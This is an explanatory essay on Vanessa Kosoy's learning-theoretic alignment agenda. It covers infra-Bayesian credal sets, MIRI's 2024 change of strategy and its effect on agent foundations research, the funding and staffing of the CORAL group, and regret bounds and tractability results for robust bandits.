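# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda after MIRI's 2024 change of strategy

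## The agenda and MIRI's change of strategy

Vanessa Kosoy works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably on what people value. Her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), is an attempt at a general mathematical theory of agents, systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compared the theory she wants with the one cryptographers have. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, or at least give good grounds for conjecturing it. The protocol can still fail if, for example, someone chooses their birthday as a password, but the proof narrows the question to whether the assumptions are true. Kosoy would like to be able to show in the same way that an AI design is aligned if certain assumptions hold.

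She starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives shorter programs more weight (a formal version of Occam's razor) and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because some of those programs never finish and no general procedure can tell which. Kosoy sees other gaps too. AIXI's goals depend only on its own observations, whereas a person can care about malaria patients they will never meet. Its hypotheses describe the data the agent receives, while a physicist's describe particles and fields. The model also gives no way to infer what an imperfect agent, such as a human, wants.

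In April 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the LTA would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would come in time. She wrote that most of the work was still ahead.

### Some terms from learning theory

A learner begins with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of its environment that it considers. For someone watching coin tosses, the class might be every possible bias from "always tails" to "always heads". Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true description, as it would if the coin had a fixed bias and the tosses were independent.

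Regret measures how much a learner loses by having to learn. If the better of two slot machines would have paid $70 over a hundred rounds and the learner, trying both, made $60, its regret is $10. Theorists look for regret bounds, which typically guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. AIXI has no such guarantee. It does best on average over a huge ensemble of hypothetical worlds, and Kosoy objects that this doesn't ensure it does well in the one we live in.

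One difficulty is irreversible mistakes, which she calls traps. Suppose that in one environment action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, and that in another environment the reverse is true. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has to pick an action, and it cannot recover from a wrong choice by learning more, so no regret bound can hold for a class that contains both environments.

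### A world too large for its hypotheses

Realizability causes a different problem, and Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a part of the LTA, in response. MIRI commissioned an introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), and work on it later continued in Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The introduction uses the coin to show what can go wrong. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed unknown bias and starts by treating all biases as equally likely. Its estimate of the probability of heads is then the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two.

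If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half. The learner has missed the pattern, but one half is the best answer its class contains. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends every run with a probability of about two thirds on the side that will not come up at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly and is wrong for longer each time, so more data doesn't help.

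A bigger hypothesis class doesn't avoid this for an agent inside the world it is trying to model. The agent's hardware is part of the environment, so a complete description of the environment would include the agent and much else. An agent can't simulate something that takes more computation than it has. For example, if two agents, Alice and Bob, each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither ever finishes.

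A reader of the introduction raised a good objection to this step, which is that learning which hypothesis is true doesn't always require simulating it. For example, suppose one function gives the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but feeding a black box a graph in which every point is connected to every other is enough to show which of the two it is using. The reply was that this is true but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived cases it is hard to believe that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the actual universe. That seems right to me, though it is a judgement about plausibility and nobody has proved it.

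Infra-Bayesianism lets the learner's hypotheses be incomplete. A hypothesis can be a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. For example, if all you know about an urn of red and black balls is that at most a quarter are red, your credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4. The learner chooses the action whose worst case over the set is best.

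The same introduction illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no", and a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may decline. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, calculates that he will gain five cents on average, so he plays. But Omega can foresee both his answers and the truth. Bob is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1). He can avoid this only by adopting some strange belief about cause and effect, such as that his answer alters the facts.

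Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every way Omega might pick, rather than a single view of how it does. Whatever answers she plans to give, she loses money under at least one of these possibilities. Declining is worth zero under all of them, so she declines.

A learner that treated everything as possible would be so cautious that it refused good bets along with bad ones. The method is therefore useful only when the learner can find partial descriptions that are true and narrow enough to act on. Kosoy's later theorems address questions such as whether it can find them, and how fast.

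### What MIRI announced, and what happened to its theorists

Kosoy did this work with MIRI's support but not as the head of a MIRI team. She had spent over 15 years in software engineering when *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) introduced her as a MIRI research associate who had started working on alignment about seven years earlier. At first she did the research in her free time. MIRI then began paying her for it, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, let her work on it full time. For a mentoring track she advertised in October 2023, MATS's *Agent Foundations* listed her as a research associate at MIRI and an executive board member of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit.

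The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent most of its existence on technical alignment research. In January 2024 it announced that public communication and policy now came first. The shift had begun earlier, with the first cuts to alignment research, which MIRI (2024) later dated to late 2020 and 2021. When MIRI announced new leadership in October 2023, it had already written that technical research was "no longer our top priority".

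Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter around this time, reported that MIRI made the decision because it had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. Stewart could point to some signs of interest. An article by Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and at a US Senate forum in December 2023 the majority leader opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. Such interest is still far from a treaty, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. MIRI also said it would continue to support various technical research programmes.

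That promise soon stopped covering MIRI's own theorists. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Agent foundations is the broad search for a mathematics of agents, and the LTA is one programme within it. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, had set up and sponsored the team, but both had lost confidence that such work would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the researchers a new focus or keeping them as an independent, separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

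Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said the decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year, and he had not yet found funding.

MIRI's end-of-year update in December 2024 does not mention the team, only continued support for "some AI alignment research efforts". A member of MIRI's communications staff, answering a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, described this as "much less than before". The closure happened because MIRI's leaders had stopped believing in the research, not because MIRI lacked money. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, although it did not know how many of its old donors would pay for policy work.

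### What a pause would be for

In an interview with Will Petillo shortly before she published a paper in May 2024, Kosoy said that she had taken no part in MIRI's pivot. She thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still "multiple decades" away. AI has advanced fast enough since then that this estimate is now the weakest part of her case. Her other argument doesn't depend on it. She asked what policy would be "buying us time for" if it succeeded in delaying dangerous AI.

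She had set out the longer version in December 2023. Kosoy (2023), in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, recommended stopping as much AI capability work as possible while theorists develop the mathematics of agents to the point where they can propose alignment methods with high confidence. Researchers would then test the theory in ways that do little harm if it is wrong, return to the mathematics when a test fails, and raise the stakes gradually until they can deploy an AI able to defend the world against unaligned ones. (Her own candidate for an alignment method is a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation.)

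The first step of that plan is very close to what MIRI now campaigns for, and both Kosoy and MIRI reject the approach of the leading AI companies, which is roughly to find a new capability, align it, check the result and move on to the next. Kosoy objects that discoveries leak to less careful developers before anyone has made them safe, that nobody can reliably check whether a system is aligned or only looks aligned, and that a sudden jump in capability could make previous safety work useless. She thinks experiments alone won't solve these problems, because without a theory one can't tell how far a trend will continue.

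Yudkowsky and Kosoy disagree about what should follow a halt. Yudkowsky favours enhancing human intelligence and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result. Kosoy doubts that this is easier than solving alignment directly. She says she has a plan for alignment and knows of no serious plan for making adults substantially cleverer. She argues that breeding or selecting for intelligence would take too long, that much of the necessary experimentation is probably illegal, and that changes to something as poorly documented as the human brain might alter people's values without anyone noticing. She accepts that enhancement could be worth pursuing alongside her own approach. She likes the idea of postponing advanced AI forever even less, because it would mean policing the whole world without AI's help and giving up enormous benefits.

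MIRI's best argument is that there may not be enough time to finish the theory, and Kosoy partly supports it. She writes that the main way her plan fails is that somebody builds an unaligned AI before the theory is ready, and she admits that the theory has "a long way to go". The theory can't protect anyone until it is finished, so if it needs ten more years of mathematics and only a few are available, a dollar spent on making a halt slightly more likely may well do more good than one spent on theorems.

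Her best reply is that a halt is worth little if nobody uses the time it provides. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, wrote that governance efforts, even successful ones, "will only buy time", and that the LTA "is how we use this time". Mathematics also takes years and trained people, which is a reason to start before the treaty. Soares and Kosoy also disagree about how much extra money would speed up the work. Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to a programme hardly helps. Kosoy thinks the opposite is true of the LTA, because it has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel.

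Readers of the June newsletter asked MIRI a similar question, which was why it would not at least host research that a pause is supposed to make room for. A staff member answered that the leadership did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member added that they personally considered the team's existence a net good. Another commenter drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking to the researchers and concluding that they would be better off raising their own money than working at an organisation that had no hope for their work.

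MIRI in effect gave a reason for not putting theory first in its own budget, and it may have been right about that. Its reason did not imply that nobody should fund theory, but the money then had to come from elsewhere. In a 2025 post, Kosoy invited mathematicians to spend a summer working on the LTA with a stipend. She later added a note that the programme would not run that year for lack of funding.

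## CORAL: people, money and recruitment

Kosoy leads CORAL, a small group that works on the LTA. It consisted of her and Appel when she applied, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, for money to hire a third researcher. According to the application, the theory's eventual uses are to prove that alignment methods work and to analyse rigorously how unaligned AI agents could become a threat.

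Kosoy's work for CORAL is hard to separate from her other positions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lists a postal address at the Technion, a university in Haifa, a second affiliation at CORAL, and an email address at ALTER. She is ALTER's director of AI research and a doctoral student in the Technion group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist. Her profile on the forum LessWrong says that her PhD research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same". A single theorem can therefore belong to her thesis, to ALTER's AI research and to CORAL, and the three affiliations don't indicate three research teams.

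The Technion connection has also affected the mathematics. Kosoy thanks Moran for suggesting she look into "apple tasting", a known learning problem in which the learner gets feedback on only one of its two possible predictions. She then proved a formal link between that problem and her own. One of the paper's main bounds also relies on a complexity measure that Moran and three colleagues introduced for hypotheses that are undefined in some situations.

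CORAL's starting date is less clear. In May 2024 Kosoy's profile described her as a researcher "supported by MIRI and LTFF" (the Long-Term Future Fund) and did not mention the group. By 19 June 2025 she was calling herself its research lead, the earliest dated mention of CORAL found. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), in a version dated 27 June, lists Appel under CORAL and Kosoy under the Technion alone. The group probably took its name between May 2024 and June 2025, though Kosoy and Appel had been working together for years by then.

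*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) lists a Delaware address for CORAL. Many American companies and charities register in Delaware without having an office there, and Kosoy is based in Israel, so this is more likely to be a legal address than a workplace. The address doesn't show whether CORAL is a charity, a company or something else.

### Where the money came from

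Kosoy posted her application on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. She asked for about a year of a new researcher's salary, plus employment costs, administration and travel to conferences. The project raised $0 and received no comments.

The application is undated, but it was written after CORAL was founded and a copy existed by March 2026, so it probably dates from 2025 or early 2026. The date matters because the application contains the only figure for the group's overall budget. Asked how much she had raised in the previous twelve months, Kosoy answered, "we spent about 400,000 USD". That is about a fourteenth of what MIRI expected to spend in 2024. She didn't say how much was left, how much each funder gave or how the spending divided between salaries and other costs.

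The first of the five sources she named was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to have AI agents model critical systems, such as infrastructure, and verify that they are safe. For the theoretical part of the programme, ARIA asked researchers to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write down models of the world, safety requirements and proofs that a controller meets those requirements. Kosoy's work fits this well, because the languages had to represent several kinds of uncertainty and ARIA wanted expertise in imprecise probability, the field to which credal sets belong.

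ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", among 22 in the theory strand, but doesn't give the amount of funding. It lists ALTER, not CORAL, as her organisation, but Kosoy counted ARIA's money as part of CORAL's funding. The simplest explanation is that ALTER held the grant and CORAL did the work. ARIA now marks the project as closed, along with six others in the strand.

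CORAL also received money from a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and draw a winner, who decides where the whole pot goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. A single winner can therefore fund a lot of mathematics, but the next winner may have no interest in it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed. It asks a panel of "recommenders" to evaluate applicants on behalf of a donor. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the donor, and Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, among the twelve recommenders. Kosoy didn't say which of the fund's rounds had supported CORAL, so the announcement doesn't show whether Soares or Bourgon recommended it.

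The remaining two sources were the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. Both paid Kosoy directly rather than giving money to CORAL as a group.

MIRI's support for Kosoy did not end when it put communication and policy first in January 2024. Her profile still listed MIRI as a supporter four months later. Kosoy and Appel also thanked MIRI for funding in their 2025 papers, although such acknowledgements can refer to payments made well before publication. The Manifund application is better evidence of continued support, because it covers a single year's spending and Kosoy wrote it after CORAL was founded.

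MIRI could close its Agent Foundations team and still fund Kosoy because she was never on it. In an older comment, she explained that as a MIRI research associate she received its funding but was "not a MIRI employee" and knew nothing of its internal operations. The payments to her are consistent with MIRI's promise to keep supporting some alignment research, though MIRI didn't name her.

MIRI's support may have since ended. In an October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak thanked only ARIA and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Authors thank the funders of a particular piece of work, so MIRI's absence is weak evidence at most. Coefficient Giving's arrival as a funder could matter more to CORAL, because it can make much larger grants than most funders in this field, but the paper does not give the size of its grant.

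### Earlier attempts to recruit

Kosoy began looking for collaborators well before CORAL. In March 2022 she advertised a job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism. The next month, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI* advertised a remote research position through ALTER, then a new charity directed by David Manheim. The researcher could work on any open problem in the agenda. In September 2022 Kosoy announced a prize, with a "fast track" into alignment research at ALTER.

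The money for the research position came from a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November. According to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* page, ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund and returned most of it. It isn't clear whether the returned money included the researcher's salary. ALTER also received $316,900 from another funder, Lightspeed Grants, specifically for learning-theoretic AI research. (The page dates its figures to July 2022, but it must have been edited later if the returned money was a consequence of the collapse.)

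If anyone took the 2022 position, they were not part of the two-person team that Kosoy later described on Manifund.

She next sought recruits through her 2023 track at MATS, a programme that matches aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. Several of her scholars completed projects, and she later cited five of these projects as examples of what a newcomer could do. To make the agenda easier to learn without her, she also published a reading list in November 2023 and a series of video lectures in October 2024.

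### The 2025 mentorship programme

In February 2025 Kosoy proposed a summer programme for two to four participants, to run from the end of May to the end of August. They would work mostly online, with a weekly video call, and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe in June. The lectures and reading list would serve as course material.

She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. She didn't require formal credentials, but applicants had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems and be at least considering a long-term career in alignment. They would also have to solve a set of mathematical problems she planned to send out in April.

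The projects were fairly modest, about the size of those her MATS scholars had done. A participant would typically take an idea Kosoy had only sketched, explain it more rigorously in a post on the Alignment Forum, and perhaps prove some basic results that later work would need. The best participants would have priority for grants or jobs she hoped to create.

Vinayak Pathak asked in the comments to see the list of projects before applying, because the application would take significant time. Kosoy added some examples. She later reported that interest had been "modest" and asked people who had decided not to apply to tell her why. Only one reader gave a reason. They had put off deciding until after a learning theory course, which they thought was loosely connected with the programme.

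The programme had at most four places, so modest interest might not have mattered much, but the funding never came. When Kosoy cancelled it, she suggested that anyone who wanted her as a mentor apply to the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings researchers from other fields into alignment work. This was similar to her earlier arrangement with MATS, in which another organisation ran the programme and she mentored. For her own programme, she would also have had to find a venue and money for stipends and travel.

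The group was able to spend $400,000 in a year but could not pay for a few summer stipends. These facts may concern different years, and grants often come with restrictions. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund were paying Kosoy personally, and ARIA was funding a specific project, so that money was not necessarily available for a summer school.

The plan also bears on Kosoy's disagreement with Soares about whether alignment researchers "stack". Her list of possible topics supports her side. But she intended to do most of the mentoring herself, and some of the projects consisted of writing up ideas that nobody had yet explained in full, so in the short run her own time would limit how fast the programme could grow, however many topics were available. For this reason, I think Soares is partly right about a group of two. His point would weaken if a first cohort could teach a second, which is the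 purpose of a mentorship programme, but CORAL has not yet had the chance to try it.

### The third researcher

The Manifund application proposed to address the same shortage by hiring one full-time researcher instead of taking on several summer participants. Kosoy planned to find the person, train them and then write papers with them. She listed three risks: she might not find anyone suitable, the person she hired might not be skilled enough, or the line of research they chose might fail. The project never got far enough on Manifund to test any of these.

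CORAL did gain another researcher. Pathak, who had asked about the project list in 2025, co-wrote the October 2026 paper on robust bandits and gave CORAL as his only affiliation. He cannot have come through the mentorship programme, because it didn't run that year. He may have joined through PIBBSS, taken a job paid for by a later grant, or started working with Kosoy and stayed. The paper doesn't show when he joined or whether CORAL employs him, so there is no good reason to assume he filled the post advertised on Manifund.

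Appel is not an author of that paper, which has no staff list. Kosoy, Appel and Pathak are the three researchers publicly linked to CORAL, but it is uncertain whether all three were working there in October 2026.

By then the group was also getting help from AI models. Kosoy and Pathak disclosed that they brainstormed with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and later GPT 6, during the few months of research that led to the paper. They proved most of the first version of their results themselves, then gave their accumulated notes to GPT 6 Astra, which improved their main bound. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, following Kosoy and Pathak's notes and several rounds of corrections.

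This weakens the case for hiring someone mainly to write out proofs, which would have been much of the 2025 participants' work. It may strengthen the case for hiring people who can choose good problems and tell whether a result matters for alignment, since they can now get through more mathematics. Kosoy's 2025 requirements tested applicants' ability to prove theorems, and a similar programme today might reasonably look for something else.

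## Learning from partial descriptions of the environment

### Two players who learn from each other

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors many times, and each assumes that the other chooses among the three moves in fixed but unknown proportions. Against such an opponent, it is sensible to count their moves and favor the move that beats the most common one. But the proportions of a player who does this aren't fixed, so Alice and Bob are both wrong about each other. They could widen the class of strategies they consider to include players who count, but the best reply to those players is to anticipate the counting, and that strategy may again lie outside the class.

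This is the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak state it for a general class of strategies, H. A strategy that has low regret against everything in H may not belong to H. If Bob uses one that doesn't, Alice faces an opponent outside her class, so realizability fails for her. A solution would be a general and natural class that contains its own learner. Researchers have made some progress with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, but the problem is still open.

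CORAL can't easily avoid unrealizable environments, because its guarantees are supposed to hold in a world with many agents, where each learner would have to model others as capable as itself. Kosoy and Pathak imagine several agents sharing a universe, some of them AIs acting for groups of users. Each agent has only partial information about what the others want and do, and the AIs have to steer events towards outcomes that are good for their users.

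The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. This guarantee is often too hard to achieve. In repeated-choice problems, it gets worse with the square root of the number of strategies in the class, and for infinite classes there may be no guarantee.

CORAL instead uses the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. For example, Alice's hypothesis might be that Bob plays rock at most half the time, whatever else he does. This hypothesis can be true even if Alice has never considered Bob's actual strategy.

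### The robust bandit

In a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Kosoy introduced the robust version in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Before play begins, an adversary picks one hypothesis from a class that the learner knows, without revealing which. The hypothesis gives each arm a credal set, the set of probability distributions that the adversary may use when the learner plays that arm. Each round then goes as follows:

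1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in that arm's credal set.
3. A random draw from the distribution gives the outcome. The learner sees it and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can choose differently every time and can react to everything that has happened so far. Kosoy (2025) explains in the journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that the adversary is mainly a metaphor for features of the real world that are difficult or impossible to model.

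The value of an arm is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for it. V* is the value of the best arm, which is the most that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee itself per round. The regret over T rounds is

R_T = T·V* − expected total reward.

For example, suppose that under hypothesis A, the adversary can set arm 1's mean reward anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, while arm 2's mean reward is 0.5. Arm 1's worst case is 0.4, so arm 2 has the better worst case and V* = 0.5. If the learner plays arm 1 a hundred times and the adversary always chooses 0.4, the learner expects to collect 40 instead of 50, and its expected regret is 10. If the adversary always chooses 0.9, the learner expects to collect 90, and its expected regret is −40. Negative regret means the learner did better than it could have guaranteed.

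Now add hypothesis B, which is the same as A with the arms swapped. If both arms always give a reward of 0.5, the learner can never determine whether A or B is true, because both allow this. Its regret is still zero under either hypothesis, since V* is 0.5 under both and the learner gets 0.5 whatever it does.

In this example the adversary can't hurt the learner without giving it evidence. If A is true and arm 1 yields 0.4, the learner loses 0.1 a round. But B implies that arm 1 yields exactly 0.5, so with enough data the learner can reject B and switch to arm 2.

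How long this takes depends on the noise. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the average of a hundred plays is typically off by about 0.05, so the learner needs roughly a hundred plays to tell 0.4 from 0.5 and loses about 10 in the process. If the adversary gives 0.49 instead, the learner loses only 0.01 per round but needs around 10,000 plays to notice, and so loses about 100. In general, a loss of ε per round can go unnoticed for about 1/ε² rounds and add up to about 1/ε. Over T rounds, the adversary does the most damage with an ε of about 1/√T, which makes the learner lose about √T in total. The theorems below are meant to achieve this rate, at which playing four times as many rounds halves the average loss per round.

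A bandit problem with two arms doesn't require new theory. Kosoy and Pathak point out that an existing algorithm, Exp3, already achieves √T regret when the number of arms is finite. The problem becomes difficult when there are too many arms to try them all.

### A √T bound for linear hypotheses

A learner with infinitely many arms cannot generalise from the ones it has tried unless its hypotheses have some structure. Kosoy's thesis assumed a linear structure, in which each hypothesis fixes certain linear relations between average quantities and leaves everything else to the adversary.

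Her journal version illustrates this with traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Another road crossing both routes carries a constant average amount of traffic. The arms are the possible timings of the lights, and the reward is higher when drivers spend less time waiting. The learner must learn the two unknown averages, while the adversary chooses how trips are split between the beach and the cinema.

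Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and picks again. The learner either gets about the reward that the chosen hypothesis guarantees or gets evidence against that hypothesis.

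The algorithm's regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The multiplier grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses and doesn't depend on the number of arms. It also becomes very large if a hypothesis's constraints only just touch the set of possible outcomes, because a tiny error about the constraints can greatly change which outcomes they allow. Kosoy's thesis showed that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

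The linear assumption rules out some very simple hypotheses, including the ones in the worked example. If the learner observes only its reward, a linear hypothesis must either fix the average reward exactly or leave it unconstrained, so it can't place the average between 0.4 and 0.9. Kosoy found in early attempts that hypotheses that consist of an inequality on the average reward often have poor regret bounds. The worked example is easy only because it has two arms. In larger problems the learner generally needs to observe more than its reward, such as how many cars used each road.

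### Which classes are learnable

In April 2025 Appel and Kosoy asked, in general, which hypothesis classes are learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^p for some p less than 1. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which other learning theorists had developed for hypotheses that are single probability distributions. It measures, roughly, how much regret per round a learner may have to risk from hypotheses that it can hardly tell apart from its current beliefs. A parameter ε sets how close to those beliefs a hypothesis has to be. If the coefficient falls quickly as ε gets smaller, a learner that is getting little reward must at least be gaining information.

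A hypothesis that describes the environment only vaguely allows everything that a more precise version allows, so data from the precise one can never refute the vague one, although the reverse is possible. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance in one direction only, by how far the learner's current beliefs lie outside what a hypothesis allows.

Their algorithm also needs to predict outcomes, so they built a predictor that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds fall outside what the hypothesis allows. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can keep profiting forever, and this limits the market's cumulative error. The limit grows only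 with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so a thousand times as many hypotheses adds about 7 to it.

The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring the contribution of prediction error, while the lower bound grows as √T. The bounds are still close enough to determine which classes are learnable, provided the learner can keep its total prediction error growing more slowly than T. A class is then learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and no algorithm can learn it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power.

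Appel and Kosoy improved regret bounds in two special cases. For linear robust bandits, they reduced the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions, Z, from Z² to Z. The second case was a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner moves through a finite set of states in episodes of fixed length, and the adversary partly controls what happens after each action. They reduced the bound's growth in this case from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes.

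The second improvement appears only after many episodes, because the new bound grows much faster with the number of states. If one puts the rewards on the same scale and ignores constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when the number of episodes, T, exceeds the number of actions times the seventh power of the number of states. With ten states and two actions, the threshold is 20 million episodes. Each episode also starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that Kosoy calls traps.

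### A learner that runs in polynomial time

None of these results put a useful limit on computing time, so a learner could need few rounds but take centuries to choose each arm. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner can have low regret and run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. In this case the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, with any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

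The arm and the average outcome together form a single vector, which the true equations confine to a flat subspace, like a plane in three-dimensional space. The learner may never discover the whole subspace, because the adversary may use only part of it. As with hypotheses A and B, the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities the adversary never uses.

The learner summarises what it has seen with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that starts small and grows in the directions where outcomes have appeared. It expands the ellipsoid gradually because observations are noisy. Without noise, it could add each new direction to its estimate of the subspace as soon as an outcome revealed it.

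Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm that divides the T rounds into blocks of n and plays a single arm throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. This choice is optimistic because the ellipsoid may leave out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't yet used. At the end of the block, the learner averages the outcomes and, if the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

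The learner may do badly throughout a block that leads to an enlargement, with a regret of up to about n. But every enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. In every other full block, the average outcome was one the learner had allowed for, and it loses only about 1/√n per round because of noise. The total regret is about n log n + T/√n. Ignoring logarithms, this is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) too. For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of around 10,000, times a factor that depends on the problem.

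The main theorem lowers the rate to √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, before the same kind of factor. GPT 6 Astra found this improvement. The better algorithm scores each arm by considering every outcome and penalizing those far from what the learner has seen. It also checks the average after every round and ends the block once the evidence of a mismatch is strong enough. A large mismatch can therefore end a block after a few rounds, while the learner can stay with an arm whose outcomes match expectations. The algorithm's regret is about λ log T + T/λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty, and setting λ to √T balances the two terms. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have a √T lower bound.

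The learner chooses the arm with the best worst case, which requires solving a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation. The result is a single maximisation with a small number of quadratic constraints, and that number does not depend on the dimensions of the arms and outcomes. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to high precision in polynomial time.

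Small changes to the set-up make the problem NP-hard, and therefore intractable unless P = NP. One such change is to have the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide probability among a finite list of possibilities) instead of a ball. This is a serious limitation because it would apply, for example, when the outcome is which symptoms a patient has. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat sides), or if the equations can multiply features of the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome together.

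In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best arm is easy given that knowledge but learning is still hard, so a good planning algorithm wouldn't always be enough.

The efficient learner doesn't apply to the traffic-light problem, because the possible timings form a box and waiting time isn't linear in them. This shows how narrow the tractable case is, though it doesn't prove that the traffic-light problem is hard. Kosoy and Pathak describe the work as "a small step" towards the learners that alignment would need.

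### What the worst-case benchmark gives up

All of these bounds compare the learner with V*, the best reward it could have guaranteed. Work on adversarial bandits usually compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is a harder target. Suppose hypothesis A is true and arm 1 gives a reward of 0.9 in each of a hundred rounds. A learner that always plays arm 2 has zero regret relative to V*, although arm 1 would have given it 40 more in total reward.

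Kosoy calls the weaker benchmark "the price we have to pay" for assuming less about the environment. She also notes that hindsight isn't well defined here, because the adversary chooses an outcome only for the arm the learner plays. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem as another reason for the weaker benchmark. It shows that in some robust reinforcement learning problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

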